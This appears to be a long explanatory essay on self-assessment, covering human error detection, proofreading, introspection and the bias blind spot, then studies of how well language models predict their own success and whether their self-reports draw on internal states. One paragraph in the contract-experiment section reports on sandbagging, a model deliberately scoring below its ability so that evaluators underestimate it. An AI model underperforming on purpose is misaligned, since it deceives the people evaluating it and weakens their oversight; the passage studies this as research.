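A typist who makes a slip has the knowledge she needs to catch it, but a student who divides by the wrong number because she misunderstands the problem will check her work with the same misunderstanding and get the same answer. The agreement may make her more confident. This is the reasoning behind the dual-burden account of the Dunning–Kruger effect, applied to a single error.

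People can correct some slips almost instantly. Rabbitt (1966) studied tasks in which people respond to a rapid series of signals, choosing each time from four or ten possible responses. Both their errors and their corrections of those errors came 100 to 150 milliseconds sooner than equivalent correct responses.

In other experiments, Rabbitt gave people no indication that they had made an error. They could still correct their errors accurately by making the response they should have made, and they were faster and more accurate at this than at making one common response to signal any error. This is odd if people first notice an error and then work out the right answer, because signalling an error takes less information than correcting it. People probably respond too early, while their brains are still processing the signal, and the right response becomes available a moment later, so they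 hardly need to search for the error or diagnose it.

Responses to the next signal fit this explanation. Rabbitt found that they were often inaccurate, but they weren't slow when the new signal called for the response the person should have made to the previous one, presumably because that response was still prepared.

### Errors in statistics problems

Allwood and Montgomery (1982), in *Detection of errors in statistical problem solving*, had ten people think aloud while they solved two statistics problems, and told ten people to check each step in various ways before going on. The solvers detected 25 of 56 errors (45%) while working on the problems. The checking instructions led them to eliminate nine errors.

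About half of the detected errors were computational. That doesn't show that computational errors are easier to catch, because people may have made more of them. Suppose people made 56 errors and detected 25, of which 12 were computational. If 15 of the 56 were computational, people caught 80% of the computational errors and 32% of the others. If 30 were, they caught 40% and 50%.

The solvers most often discovered an error by noticing that a computation produced an extreme value. An average height of 17 metres is obviously wrong, whether it came from a misplaced decimal point or a misunderstood formula. But a student who gets 1.74 metres instead of 1.71 has no such reason to check. An omitted step can be especially hard to notice because it leaves nothing on the page that looks wrong.

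*Detection of Everyday Errors* classifies how people realised they had made an error, using nearly 600 slips and mistakes from a diary study. The errors range from clumsy movements to memory lapses and errors of judgement. Because people can't record errors that never came to light, a diary study can show how they catch errors but not what share they catch.

How much weight to give "I checked it and found nothing wrong" depends on the share of errors the checker catches. Suppose 30% of a company's reports contain an error, and the writers never flag an error that isn't there. If the errors are slips and writers catch 80% of them, a clean check lowers the chance that a report contains an error from 30% to 8%. If they are mistakes and writers catch only 10%, the chance falls only to 28%.

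### Proofreading one's own writing

Many writers believe they overlook errors in their own text that they would see in someone else's. Daneman and Stainton tested this in 1993. Participants spent 30 minutes writing an essay about student life, and 20 minutes later they proofread one of three texts: their own essay, another person's essay they had already seen in an error-free version, or another person's essay they had not seen. The errors included real words in the wrong place, as in "The best part of student like is socializing."

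When proofreading, participants found fewer errors in their own essays than in unfamiliar essays by others. But they found more errors in another person's essay if they had seen the correct version first, perhaps because they could compare the page with what they remembered. Writers know their own text far better, and may read what they expect to see. Other experiments found that proofreaders are less accurate on common words and in predictable sentences.

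In a second experiment, Daneman and Stainton made participants wait two weeks before proofreading, which weakens familiarity with the essay but doesn't change who wrote it. They concluded that the disadvantage probably comes from extreme familiarity with the text rather than from having written it.

The disadvantage also doesn't apply to every error. In a later experiment, a computer program replaced small grammatical words, such as prepositions, with wrong ones in people's own passages and in other people's. The results favoured the idea that people readily notice errors they didn't make in a text they know well. An author may therefore be good at spotting errors an editor has introduced into her article, even if she is poor at spotting her own typing errors.

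### Rejecting one's own argument

A flawed argument is harder to check than a misspelt word, because its writer usually thinks the conclusion is true. In *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2016) got people to judge their own arguments as if a stranger had written them. They gave 237 Americans five short logic problems, each with an unstated premise. For each problem, participants chose one of five answers and explained their choice.

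They then saw the problems again, each with a reminder of their own answer and an answer and argument supposedly from another participant, and could change their minds. On the fourth problem, the researchers presented people's own answer and argument as the other participant's, and the reminder showed an answer they hadn't given. This was the most common wrong answer if they had been right, and the right answer if they had been wrong.

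When the researchers later described the trick, 53% of participants said they had noticed it. The table shows how often the other participants rejected their own arguments, and includes the results of a second experiment on 174 people.

| Participant's original answer | Rejected own argument, experiment 1 | Rejected own argument, experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | 18 of 44 (41%) | 16 of 37 (43%) |
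| Invalid | 42 of 64 (66%) | 34 of 49 (69%) |
| Both | 60 of 108 (56%) | 50 of 86 (58%) |

In the second experiment, participants gave a quick, intuitive answer, then wrote an argument for it and could change the answer. Only 23 of 164 did, and those who had started with an invalid answer were about as likely to change it (17%) as those who had started with a valid one (13%). Writing an argument therefore did almost nothing to help people tell their good answers from their bad ones. Seeing the problem a second time didn't seem to improve their answers either.

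This study's result is harder to interpret because the analysis left out people who said they had noticed the trick. *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, an article in Discover magazine, points out that these people tended to be the better reasoners, and that some of those left in may not have paid much attention to the problems or to their own answers. In the first experiment, 64% of people with the right answer said they had noticed, compared with 41% of people with a wrong one. If everyone who noticed would otherwise have accepted their own argument, the overall rejection rate would have been about a quarter instead of 56%. But only 32% of those who claimed to have noticed could say which problem the researchers had altered, so some of them may have been fooled too.

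A more basic problem is that the trick changed two things at once. Participants believed that a stranger had written the argument and that they themselves had given a different answer. Someone who lazily kept whatever answer the reminder showed would count as having rejected her own argument.

Among people who missed the trick in the first experiment, the share of valid answers rose from 41% to 62%. But 64 of these 108 people had originally been wrong, and the reminder gave all of them the right answer. If everyone had kept the answer in the reminder without thinking, the share would still have risen to 59%.

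The difference between the two rejection rates is better evidence, because people who automatically sided with the answer in the reminder would reject valid and invalid arguments equally often. It shows that people distinguished valid arguments from invalid ones, though perhaps not by examining them. A person who had been wrong now saw the right answer next to her old one, and may have recognised it as better.

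### Familiarity, commitment and self-esteem

An author differs from an outside reader in at least three ways that could affect how many errors she finds. She knows the work well, she is committed to its conclusion, and an error would reflect badly on her. Researchers can separate these causes by finding cases where only one of them applies:

| Case | Familiarity predicts missed errors | Commitment predicts missed errors | Self-esteem predicts missed errors |
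|---|---|---|---|
| A colleague's neutral text that one knows almost by heart | Yes | No | No |
| A stranger's new argument for something one believes | No | Yes | No |
| One's own forgotten essay, defending a view one has since dropped | No | No | Yes |

The proofreading experiments support familiarity as the explanation, at least for typing errors. Familiarity explains the results with arguments less well, because many participants rejected arguments they had written only minutes earlier, which should still have been highly familiar.

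Trouche and colleagues attribute their results to people's commitment to their own conclusions. They cite earlier research in which people who agreed with a conclusion accepted most arguments for it and were worse at telling valid arguments from invalid ones. People nearly always agree with the conclusions they argue for, so on this account they check their own arguments leniently too. If so, a colleague who shares a person's opinion may be little better than that person at finding the flaw in their argument.

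Mercier and Sperber (2019) describe a test in which people received equally strong arguments from sources they either highly trusted or highly distrusted. The source did not seem to affect how they evaluated the arguments. However, the test provides little evidence about self-esteem, because distrusting a stranger is different from having one's own reputation at stake.

Self-esteem could have affected participants in the experiment with the logic problems in two ways. They might have found it easier to reject an argument they thought was a stranger's because its flaws didn't embarrass them, or they might have rejected it to defend the answer they thought was theirs. To separate these effects, researchers could present people's own arguments as a stranger's while truthfully reminding them of their own answers, but more people would probably notice the trick.

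### Explaining one's own behaviour

To diagnose an error, people sometimes have to explain why they made it. A doctor who missed a fracture may say that she was tired, or that the patient's account misled her. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) that people often have little or no direct access to the causes of their judgements.

In one study, shoppers compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a row. They chose the pair on the far right most often, 40% of the time. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and when the researchers asked about it, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

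Some of the shoppers who denied that position influenced their choice may have been right, because a quarter of shoppers would have chosen the pair on the right even if position had no effect. But those who praised the quality of their pair must have been wrong about what set it apart, because the pairs were identical.

Nisbett and Wilson thought people explain their own feelings and behavior by looking for a plausible cause, much as an observer would. This method often gives the right answer. A man who says he is irritable because he slept badly may well be right, but his wife could have worked it out just as easily. A correct explanation therefore does not prove that someone has privileged access, which is information about oneself that an observer lacks.

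In *Self-Knowledge*, Wilson and Dunn (2004) distinguish two obstacles to knowing oneself. People may want to keep unpleasant thoughts out of mind, and they can't access much of the mind through introspection even when they want to. Wilson and Dunn consider the second obstacle more pervasive. They describe, for example, joggers who gave higher estimates of a hill's slope after a long run but could still accurately set a tilting board to match it. The joggers had no obvious motive to exaggerate the slope, and they apparently didn't use the information that guided their hands when they gave their spoken estimates.

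*Verbal Reports as Data* (Ericsson and Simon, 1980), the strongest reply to Nisbett and Wilson, distinguishes explaining one's behaviour from saying what is on one's mind. Ericsson and Simon argue that people who think aloud put into words the information they are attending to in short-term memory. Such reports can be accurate. In their view, errors arise when researchers ask people about something they never attended to, so they have to guess. A student can truthfully say "I'm adding the column again" while she does it, even if she can't explain why she trusted the first total.

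The two positions are largely compatible. If the shoppers did not attend to the position of the stockings, thinking aloud would not have revealed its influence. But the reply means that a report's reliability depends on what the person is asked and when.

*The validity of verbal protocols* (Russo, Johnson and Stephens, 1989) compared thinking aloud during a task with reporting one's thoughts afterwards, using four tasks. The later reports contained substantial forgetting or fabrication in all four. Thinking aloud relies much less on memory, but it generally slowed people down, and it changed their accuracy in two tasks, simple addition and choosing between gambles. It may therefore also have changed how many errors the solvers in the statistics study made or caught.

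People can also give reasons for choices they never made. Trouche and colleagues describe a 2012 experiment in which Hall, Johansson and Strandberg asked people how far they agreed with various moral statements, then secretly reversed some of their answers. More than half of the participants often missed the change and gave coherent, detailed arguments for the opposite of their original opinion. Those arguments can't have been the reasons for their original answers. A fluent justification is therefore weak evidence that someone knows how she reached a decision, though she may still have real reasons for decisions nobody has altered.

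### The bias blind spot

Emily Pronin, Daniel Lin and Lee Ross gave the name "bias blind spot" to people's tendency to see bias more readily in others than in themselves. In surveys reported in their paper *The Bias Blind Spot* (2002), people rated themselves as less prone to various biases than the average American, their classmates or other travellers at an airport.

Any one such claim may be true, as with other comparisons with an average person. A follow-up study gave stronger evidence. Participants who had rated themselves as better than average read how this bias might have affected their ratings, but still insisted that the ratings were accurate and objective. In another study, people explained test results in ways that favoured themselves, and regarded a peer's self-serving explanation as biased but their own as unbiased.

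A wish to look good may contribute to this, but people also use different evidence to judge themselves and others. They judge a colleague's fairness by what he does, and their own partly by whether they remember trying to be fair. If bias works outside awareness, even an accurate memory of trying is almost no evidence of whether the decision was fair. People may also misjudge others, for example by seeing bias in a colleague merely because he disagrees with them.

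A manager who wonders whether she favours applicants from her old university won't learn much by examining her thoughts as she reads their applications. She would learn more by having someone remove the universities' names from a random half of a large pile, grading all the applications, and checking whether applicants from her old university get lower grades when she can't tell where they studied.

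## How well AI systems predict whether they will succeed

Researchers can ask a language model for thousands of predictions, far more than the hundred or so a student might have patience for. They can then have the model attempt every task separately and compare each prediction with the result. They can also measure some of the model's confidence directly from its calculations, without asking for it. These methods often give different results, so any claim that a model is "confident" depends on which method researchers used.

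### Four ways to measure a model's confidence

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Before writing each token, it calculates a probability for every possible next token. If it gives the letter B a probability of 0.8 on a multiple-choice question, researchers can treat that as 80% confidence in B. This works less well when the model answers in its own words. A model might give "Paris" a probability of 0.5 and "The capital is Paris" a probability of 0.4, so either number alone understates its confidence in Paris.

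Researchers can instead ask the model to state a percentage. *Before You Interpret the Profile* (2026) cites earlier work in which models mostly stated values between 80% and 100% and used few distinct values. In *The Metacognitive Probe* (2026), an exploratory test of eight models, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash stated a confidence of 100 on eleven of twelve factual questions and 95 on the twelfth, whether or not its answers were right. Such uniform confidence can hardly separate right answers from wrong ones. On another set of questions, the same model's confidence rose with its accuracy (correlation .55), so a good result on one task doesn't guarantee a good result on another.

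A third method is to ask the same question several times and count how often the answers agree. If eight out of ten answers are the same, the model's confidence is 80%. A refinement called semantic entropy first groups the answers by meaning, so that different wordings of one answer don't count as disagreement. But this method measures how consistent a model is with itself, and a model that has learned a false date may repeat it every time. MIT's *A better method for identifying overconfident large language models* makes this criticism.

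Finally, researchers can let the model choose between attempting a task and declining it or passing it to someone else. This choice depends on both the model's estimate of its chance of success and how high that chance must be for it to attempt the task. If two models both estimate a 70% chance, one that attempts any task above 60% will try, while one that only attempts tasks above 80% will decline. A model that declines more tasks may therefore just be more cautious. *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, an interim research report, attributes some of the differences between models to such thresholds.

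In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) used Qwen3-4B, a small model, to compare several methods on the same mathematics problems. They scored each method by macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if the method identifies both the problems the model can solve and those it can't.

| Basis of the judgement | Macro F1 |
|---|---|
| The question alone (best method) | 0.57 |
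| Lowest token probability in one answer | 0.76 |
| Agreement among five answers | 0.78 |
| Semantic entropy of five answers | 0.75 |

None of these methods trained the model to judge itself. The methods that used an answer did much better than those that used only the question, presumably because an attempt reveals difficulties that the question doesn't. They also take more computation, since the model has to produce one or more full solutions before anyone can tell whether the question was worth attempting.

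### How training changes calibration

In an influential early study, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath and colleagues distinguished the probability that a model knows the answer, which it estimates before answering, from the probability that its answer is true, which it estimates afterwards. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the models in the study gave well-calibrated scores on various kinds of multiple-choice question.

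There is a good reason to expect calibrated token probabilities from a model that has only learned to predict text. Developers train such a model with a penalty that depends on the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. If a token follows a certain kind of passage with frequency $q$, and the model gives it a probability of $p$, the average penalty is at least:

$$-q\log p - (1-q)\log(1-p)$$

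This is smallest when $p$ equals $q$. The penalty therefore works like the payments that make honesty the most profitable answer for people.

Companies then train their models to give answers that people approve of. Typically, people compare answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the first model learns to write answers that the second scores highly. This stage no longer specifically rewards calibration. *Agentic Large Language Models* reports that such training made the answer probabilities of OpenAI's GPT-4 less well calibrated, possibly because the scoring models tend to give confident answers higher scores. However, Yang and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which the percentages that such models stated were sometimes better calibrated than their token probabilities.

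The chat format also contributes to overconfidence. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested six models and separated the effect of the format from that of instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow requests. Instruction tuning harmed calibration by itself. In the chat format, the models were also up to 26% more confident in their own answer than in an identical answer that appeared to come from the user. Presenting the model's answer as the user's improved calibration without retraining.

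Training for correct answers could have a similar effect to training for approval. Suppose a model earns 1 point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, so the model never gains by admitting ignorance. Developers can change this by also rewarding calibrated confidence, and Yang and colleagues cite a method that does so.

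The evidence on what happens without such a reward is indirect and comes from reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps and which developers train heavily on problems with checkable answers. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that reasoning models gave more nuanced confidence estimates than other models. Contrary to their expectations, Barkan and colleagues found that reasoning models predicted their success on long coding tasks no more accurately than other models, and sometimes less accurately. Reasoning models differ from other models in more than this training, so neither comparison isolates its effect.

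### Predicting success before trying

Barkan and colleagues ran the most detailed study of how confident AI systems are before they attempt a task. Across three experiments, they tested Meta's Llama 3, 3.1 and 4, OpenAI's GPT-4o, 4.1, 4.5, 5.1 and o1, and several of Anthropic's Claude models, including Haiku 3.5, Opus 4 and versions of Sonnet from 3.5 to 4.5.

The first experiment used the 1,140 Python tasks described earlier. The researchers told each model that it might have to solve the problem later, and that failing after predicting success would be a very serious mistake. Every model still overestimated how many tasks it would solve. Among the Claude models, overestimation fell steadily as general ability rose, and AUROC tended to improve, but most still had a lower AUROC than several Llama and GPT models. The Llama and GPT models showed no such trends, so a more capable model did not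 necessarily predict its own success better.

In the second experiment, each model worked as a contractor. The researchers offered it nine Python tasks, one after another. For each task, the model stated its chance of success and accepted or declined. A correct program earned $1 and an incorrect one cost $1. The model could see all its earlier contracts, including its programs and whether they had worked. Each model went through 512 sequences of contracts, one for every possible order of solvable and unsolvable tasks. Since half the tasks were solvable, a model that accepted everything or declined everything would earn nothing on average.

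GPT-4.1 hardly changed its predictions over the nine contracts, and its average profit stayed near zero. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting about half the time, as a perfect predictor would, and its profits rose. The other Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also learned to earn considerably more, but Claude Opus 4 did worse than every Sonnet model. No model fully corrected its estimates. Even after failing half of the earlier tasks, they all still predicted an average chance of success above 50%.

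Most of the additional profit came from greater caution. If $a_s$ is the share of solvable tasks a model accepts and $a_f$ is the share of unsolvable ones, then:

$$\text{average profit per contract} = \tfrac{1}{2}(a_s - a_f)$$

Suppose a model's estimates follow bell curves of equal width for solvable and unsolvable tasks, and their AUROC is 0.64. If the model accepts about 95% of contracts, it earns less than 3 cents per contract. If it becomes stricter and accepts only half, it earns about 10 cents, although it is no better at telling the tasks apart. This is roughly what happened with the Sonnet models, whose AUROC improved little or not at all.

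The models' instructions also said that failing on an accepted contract meant they had been overconfident and should be more judicious in future. The experiment therefore shows which models act on this advice when they have a record of their failures, but not which would become more cautious without the advice.

The models' decisions were sensible, given their predictions. When a success earns as much as a failure loses, accepting every task with a chance of success above 50% gives the highest average profit. Barkan and colleagues looked for the confidence threshold that best explained each model's choices, allowing it to change with the model's accumulated profit, and found that the models followed their thresholds quite consistently. The models were also risk-averse and required better than even odds. This explains why a small drop in confidence could make a model decline many more contracts.

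If a model states an 80% chance of success on tasks it solves half the time, its estimates imply an average profit of 60 cents per contract, but it only breaks even on average. Better reasoning about risk wouldn't help much, because the error is in the estimate. The close link between estimates and choices also suggests that the stated percentages were not arbitrary, although it doesn't prove that they caused the choices.

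Overconfidence would also interfere with sandbagging, in which a model deliberately scores below its ability on a test so that people underestimate it. Suppose a model aims to solve exactly 50 of 100 tasks. It believes it can solve 90, but it can solve only 60 of those. If it attempts 50 of the 90 at random and deliberately fails the rest, it will solve about 33. Barkan and colleagues think current models would undershoot their targets by enough for evaluators to notice.

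### Predictions during a long task

The third experiment used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks in which a model fixes a bug in an existing software project. The model could make up to 70 tool calls, such as running a command or editing a file, and after each one it estimated its chance of eventually succeeding. Barkan and colleagues tested ten configurations, five from OpenAI and five from Anthropic, and expected the estimates to improve as the models learned more about the task.

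Only GPT-4o, the weakest model in this experiment, became substantially less overconfident as it worked. All the Sonnet models became more overconfident. Their AUROC rose during the early steps because they quickly gained confidence on tasks they would go on to solve. It later fell below its starting level because their confidence also gradually rose on tasks they would fail. For several Sonnet models, AUROC recovered when they reflected on the finished work. Most OpenAI models got better at distinguishing tasks they would solve from tasks they would fail as they worked, but GPT-5.1 with reasoning switched on did not.

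Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, studied later models on 100 harder tasks from SWE-bench Pro, which required changes to about four files on average. One run of a model attempted each task, and separate runs of the same model estimated the chance that the attempt would succeed. Some estimated before the attempt, after reading the project's files but without running any code. Others reviewed the finished work, and a third group reviewed it with instructions to look for bugs first. Each cell in the table gives the average estimate, followed by the AUROC.

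| Model | Tasks solved | Before the attempt | Ordinary review | Search for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70%, 0.62 | 73%, 0.58 | 61%, 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99%, 0.53 | 77%, 0.51 | 62%, 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64%, 0.64 | 61%, 0.55 | 47%, 0.64 |

All the average estimates are far too high, and hearing Gemini's 99% before every task would not help a manager tell which tasks to worry about. If the tests rejected some correct solutions, that would explain part of the gap, but it is unlikely to explain a gap of 77 points.

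All three models distinguished successes from failures slightly better before the attempt than in an ordinary review afterwards, although the reviewers had more information. With only 100 tasks, none of these differences is statistically significant. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking solution distracts the reviewer from how hard the task was. In one case, a run estimated a 45% chance of success because the task depended on knowing an exact setting in another program. A reviewer shown the tidy solution estimated 82%, but the solution failed.

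Searching for bugs lowered the models' estimates, but not always because they found more of the faulty solutions. GPT-5.2-Codex's average estimate fell by 11 points on successful attempts and 12 on failed ones, so its estimates became lower but no more informative. Estimates fell more on failed attempts than on successful ones for Gemini (18 points against 5) and Claude (16 against 8), which would be an improvement, but these differences could be due to chance.

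Estimates made partway through the work became too low. Claude's average estimate fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, below its true success rate. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.62 to 0.52, because it lost confidence in good and bad attempts alike. The Sonnet models in Barkan and colleagues' experiment instead became more confident as they worked. The difference may be because those models were rating work they were still doing, whereas here Claude rated a half-finished attempt in a separate run. The models and tasks also differed, so this is only a guess.

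Optimistic forecasts from three models were little better evidence of success than one model's, because the models tended to make the same errors. In 87% of cases, all three agreed before the attempt on whether the task would succeed, but only 13% of these shared predictions were right.

### Knowing oneself or knowing the task

A model can have a good AUROC even if its predictions use no information about its own abilities. Suppose every model can solve the same 40 out of 100 tasks, no model can solve another 40, and each model can solve a different 10 of the remaining 20. A model that bases its predictions only on how hard tasks generally are might give a 90% chance of success for the first group, 10% for the second and 50% for the third. Its AUROC would be 0.98 across all 100 tasks, but 0.5 on the 20 where models' abilities differ.

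*LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) tested whether models that differed in confidence also differed in performance, using 20 leading models and six sets of questions. When the researchers removed the questions on which all the models agreed, the relationship between confidence and performance collapsed. It seemed to hold in mathematics, but only because reasoning models tried to solve the problems before saying whether they could.

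Barkan and colleagues' contract experiment has the same limitation. They built it from 271 tasks that all their original models had solved and 193 that all had failed, replacing a few for the two models they added later. A model could therefore earn the maximum just by identifying which tasks were hard for language models in general. The first experiment used all 1,140 tasks, but its AUROC still combines a model's information about the tasks with its information about itself.

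Having a model attempt the same task several times can also help separate confidence based on the task's difficulty from confidence based on how the attempt is going. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) tested two small Qwen2.5 models in ALFWorld, a simulated household where models do chores by typing commands. In the first few steps, before any special training, the models' confidence distinguished well between tasks they would complete and tasks they would not, with an AUROC of about 0.83 for both. For successful and failed attempts at the same task, the AUROC was 0.61 for the smaller model and 0.46 for the larger. These last two figures are based on only about 20 tasks each, but the drop is large. Early on, the models' confidence reflected how hard a chore was much more than how well the attempt was going.

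An estimate based on general knowledge of difficulty is still useful. A company deciding which jobs to give a model needs the estimate to be right, whether or not it comes from self-knowledge. But another model or an experienced programmer could supply the same estimate.

### Training a model to assess itself

Yang and colleagues tried to train models to predict whether they could solve a problem. They used six small open models from the Qwen3 and OLMo2 families. Each model made five attempts at every problem. The researchers labelled a mathematics problem as solvable if at least one attempt was right, but required three right attempts for multiple-choice science questions, which are easier to guess. They then trained each model to choose between solving a problem itself and handing it to a stronger system.

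The same network both judges and solves problems, so training it to judge can change what it is able to solve. Suppose a model can solve 60 out of 100 problems and learns to predict success on exactly those 60. If the training also leaves it able to solve only 20 of those 60, it will be overconfident by 40 percentage points, even though its predictions match its original ability exactly.

The simplest method, which trained models only to reproduce the correct label, made them much worse at solving problems. On average, they kept 33.7% of their original performance in mathematics and 19.9% in science. The loss varied widely: in mathematics, Qwen3-8B kept 89% of its performance, but Qwen3-4B kept only 13%. During training on science questions, Qwen3-4B's answers increasingly matched the original labels while its ability to solve the problems declined. The researchers therefore had every trained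 model attempt the problems again and judged its self-assessments against its new results.

Models that learned to write an explanation before the label kept between 83% and 91% of their performance on average. Reinforcement learning worked best overall. The model wrote its own explanation and decision, and received a reward when the decision matched the label. With this method, the models kept about 100% of their performance, and Qwen3-4B's macro F1 rose from 0.51 to 0.80 in mathematics and from 0.42 to 0.64 in science. For Qwen3-14B in science, however, learning from written explanations gave slightly better self-assessments.

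The training taught some models how often to attempt a problem themselves, but not which problems to attempt. After learning from a stronger model's explanations, Qwen3-4B chose to attempt 82.4% of the mathematics problems itself and could solve 81.8%. Only 79.0% of its decisions were right, fewer than if it had attempted every problem. With reinforcement learning, 87.8% of its decisions were right.

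Yang and colleagues also checked whether the trained models had learned about themselves or only about which problems are hard. They gave 722 Python problems to two models trained on mathematics or science. Before training, both had chosen to attempt every problem. The researchers compared the trained models' decisions about which problems to attempt with the models' own success rates and with those of OLMoE, an unrelated model. A model's decisions correlated with its own success rate at .22 to .32 when OLMoE's was held constant, and with OLMoE's at only .04 to .09 when its own was held constant. The models had therefore learned something specific to themselves, though not much.

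This result is compatible with the lack of self-knowledge in the 20 leading models, because nobody had trained those models for this task. The method is already useful in practice. When Qwen3-4B passed its low-confidence mathematics problems to a much larger model, the pair answered 80% correctly, compared with 72% when the same number of problems was passed on at random. However, all these problems had answers that a computer could check, and most were far shorter than a real software project. We don't yet know whether the method works as well for large models on long tasks.

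### People and models on the same questions

Most findings about people come from different tasks than findings about models, so comparing them is risky. Cash and colleagues avoided this problem by giving people and models the same trivia questions and hand-drawn pictures to interpret. According to *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (2025), both tended to be overconfident, and their confidence was about equally good at separating right answers from wrong ones. Barkan and colleagues, describing the same study, say the models' estimates were typically at least as accurate as people's.

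Xu and colleagues compared models' advance estimates on multiple-choice questions with results from human psychology. Barkan and colleagues found that task difficulty affected the models' calibration less than it affects people's. Both studies found that many models were more overconfident after answering than before. In Zell and Krizan's averages for people, self-ratings tracked ability almost equally well whether people made them before or after doing the task, so neither models nor people seem to learn as much from an attempt as one might expect.

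*Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025) is less favourable to models, finding that they overestimated their accuracy far more than people with similar accuracy did. People answered 66% of the questions correctly and thought they had answered 70% correctly. Matching on accuracy makes the comparison fair, because anyone who does badly has more room to overestimate.

When people said they were 100% sure, they were right 81% of the time, roughly the same as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. People's accuracy fell by only about half a point for each point their confidence dropped, so someone who said 60% would be right about 61% of the time. People were therefore less overconfident when they were less sure, while the models' overconfidence didn't shrink in this way.

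These studies are more compatible than they seem. Cash and colleagues' finding is about discrimination, the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones, and a model can match people on that while being far more overconfident. The studies also used different questions and different models, and most of the models are now old. They give no reason to think that models are always worse than people at judging themselves, but a reader shouldn't treat a model's stated 70% confidence the same way as a person's.

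### A Dunning–Kruger pattern in models

*Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* (2025) tested six models on multiple-choice questions about 37 programming languages. The weaker models, such as Mistral and Phi-3, overestimated their performance, while the confidence of stronger models, such as GPT-4o, was closer to their performance or too low. Another study, which compared people and models at similar accuracy, also links the models' overconfidence to the Dunning–Kruger effect.

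As with people, this pattern can arise without any difference in insight. Suppose every model states an average confidence of 80%. A model that gets 40% of the questions right will overestimate itself by 40 points, one that gets 80% right will be accurate, and one that gets 90% right will underestimate itself by 10. Similarly, *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* found that models were most overconfident on hard tests and underconfident on easy ones, as one would expect if confidence varies less than accuracy does.

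Bad luck on a test can make a student's reasonable self-estimate look inflated. This is less of a problem with AI models, because they can answer thousands of questions. But even with large samples, the weakest models can overestimate themselves most simply because confidence is high on average and only weakly related to ability. A graph of six models showing this pattern fits that explanation as well as the claim that weak models are especially bad at recognizing their errors.

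To separate the two, researchers would have to show that weaker models also have lower metacognitive efficiency, a measure that adjusts for their lower performance. *Before You Interpret the Profile* cites a 2026 analysis in which this adjustment completely reversed the ranking of the models.

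## Whether an AI system's self-report draws on its internal state

A language model that writes "I'm probably wrong about this" may be responding to a signal inside its network, or it may be repeating a phrase that people often use in similar places. The words are the same either way, but only a response to an internal signal can give a listener information that a well-informed outsider could not.

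### Where a model's statements about itself come from

A model can draw on at least five sources when it describes itself, and one statement may combine several of them.

| Source | Example | Who else could make the statement |
|---|---|---|
| Training text about people and earlier models | "I sometimes make mistakes in arithmetic" | Anyone who has read the same text |
| The developer's instructions | "I can't search the web" | Anyone who has seen the instructions |
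| The conversation | "My second answer was wrong", after a user's correction | Anyone reading along |
| Trained answers about its character | "I try to be open about my uncertainty" | Anyone who knows how the developer trained it |
| Signals inside the network | "I don't know this one", because the fact is only weakly stored | Nobody who has only the outside evidence |

A model's statement about itself can be accurate without drawing on privileged access to its internal state. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of GPT-4o correctly stating that it is GPT-4o from OpenAI, which it probably learned from its training or instructions. A model that says it is bad at three-digit multiplication is a less clear case. If its training included a lot of negative feedback on multiplication, another model could reach the same conclusion from that feedback. Without such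 feedback, the statement might reflect information that only the model itself can access.

Everything a model writes depends trivially on its internal state. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) point out in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that a model also uses its internal state to judge whether a text is positive or negative, yet nobody calls that introspection. A test of privileged access therefore has to compare the model with an outsider given the same external evidence.

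### Comparing a model with an informed outsider

Binder and colleagues designed the test that most later work uses or criticises. It compares two models, A and B:

1. Record how A answers a large set of prompts.
2. Train A to predict properties of its own answers, such as whether a number it would give is even.
3. Train B to predict the same properties of A's answers, using the same examples.
4. Ask both models about A's answers to new kinds of prompt.
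5. Swap the roles, to check that A didn't win simply by being the better model.

If two models each predict their own answers better than the other model can, each is probably using information about itself that the training examples don't contain. In one experiment, Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own answers correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o predicted its own answers correctly 49.4% of the time, and Llama predicted GPT-4o's 36.6% of the time. More examples didn't close the gap, since GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama levelled off at about 35%. The older GPT-3.5 had an advantage of less than one percentage point in predicting its own answers.

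Binder and colleagues then trained GPT-4o further on answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which also changed how it answered other prompts. They didn't train it to predict its new behaviour. On prompts where its answers had changed, it predicted the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time. A model that had only memorised facts about itself should have kept predicting the old behaviour.

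"Looking Inward" suggests that the model simulates itself: it works out the answer it would give, then reports the property it was asked about. This would explain why the models failed to predict the length of a response or the main character's name in a story they would write, since a long text is hard to simulate in one step. The models also had no advantage over another model in predicting whether they would change an answer when a user asked "Are you sure?" Llama's predictions about itself were 74.5% accurate, and GPT-4o's predictions about Llama were 76.5% accurate.

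Simulation is less useful for predicting whether an answer will be correct. Suppose a model correctly predicts that it will answer "1947" to a history question. It still has to estimate whether 1947 is right, and another model that sees the answer can do that too. Binder and colleagues note that a model has no direct access to the truth about a question. To estimate better than the other model, it would need some other private signal, such as how firmly it has stored the date.

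### Similar models and a stricter definition

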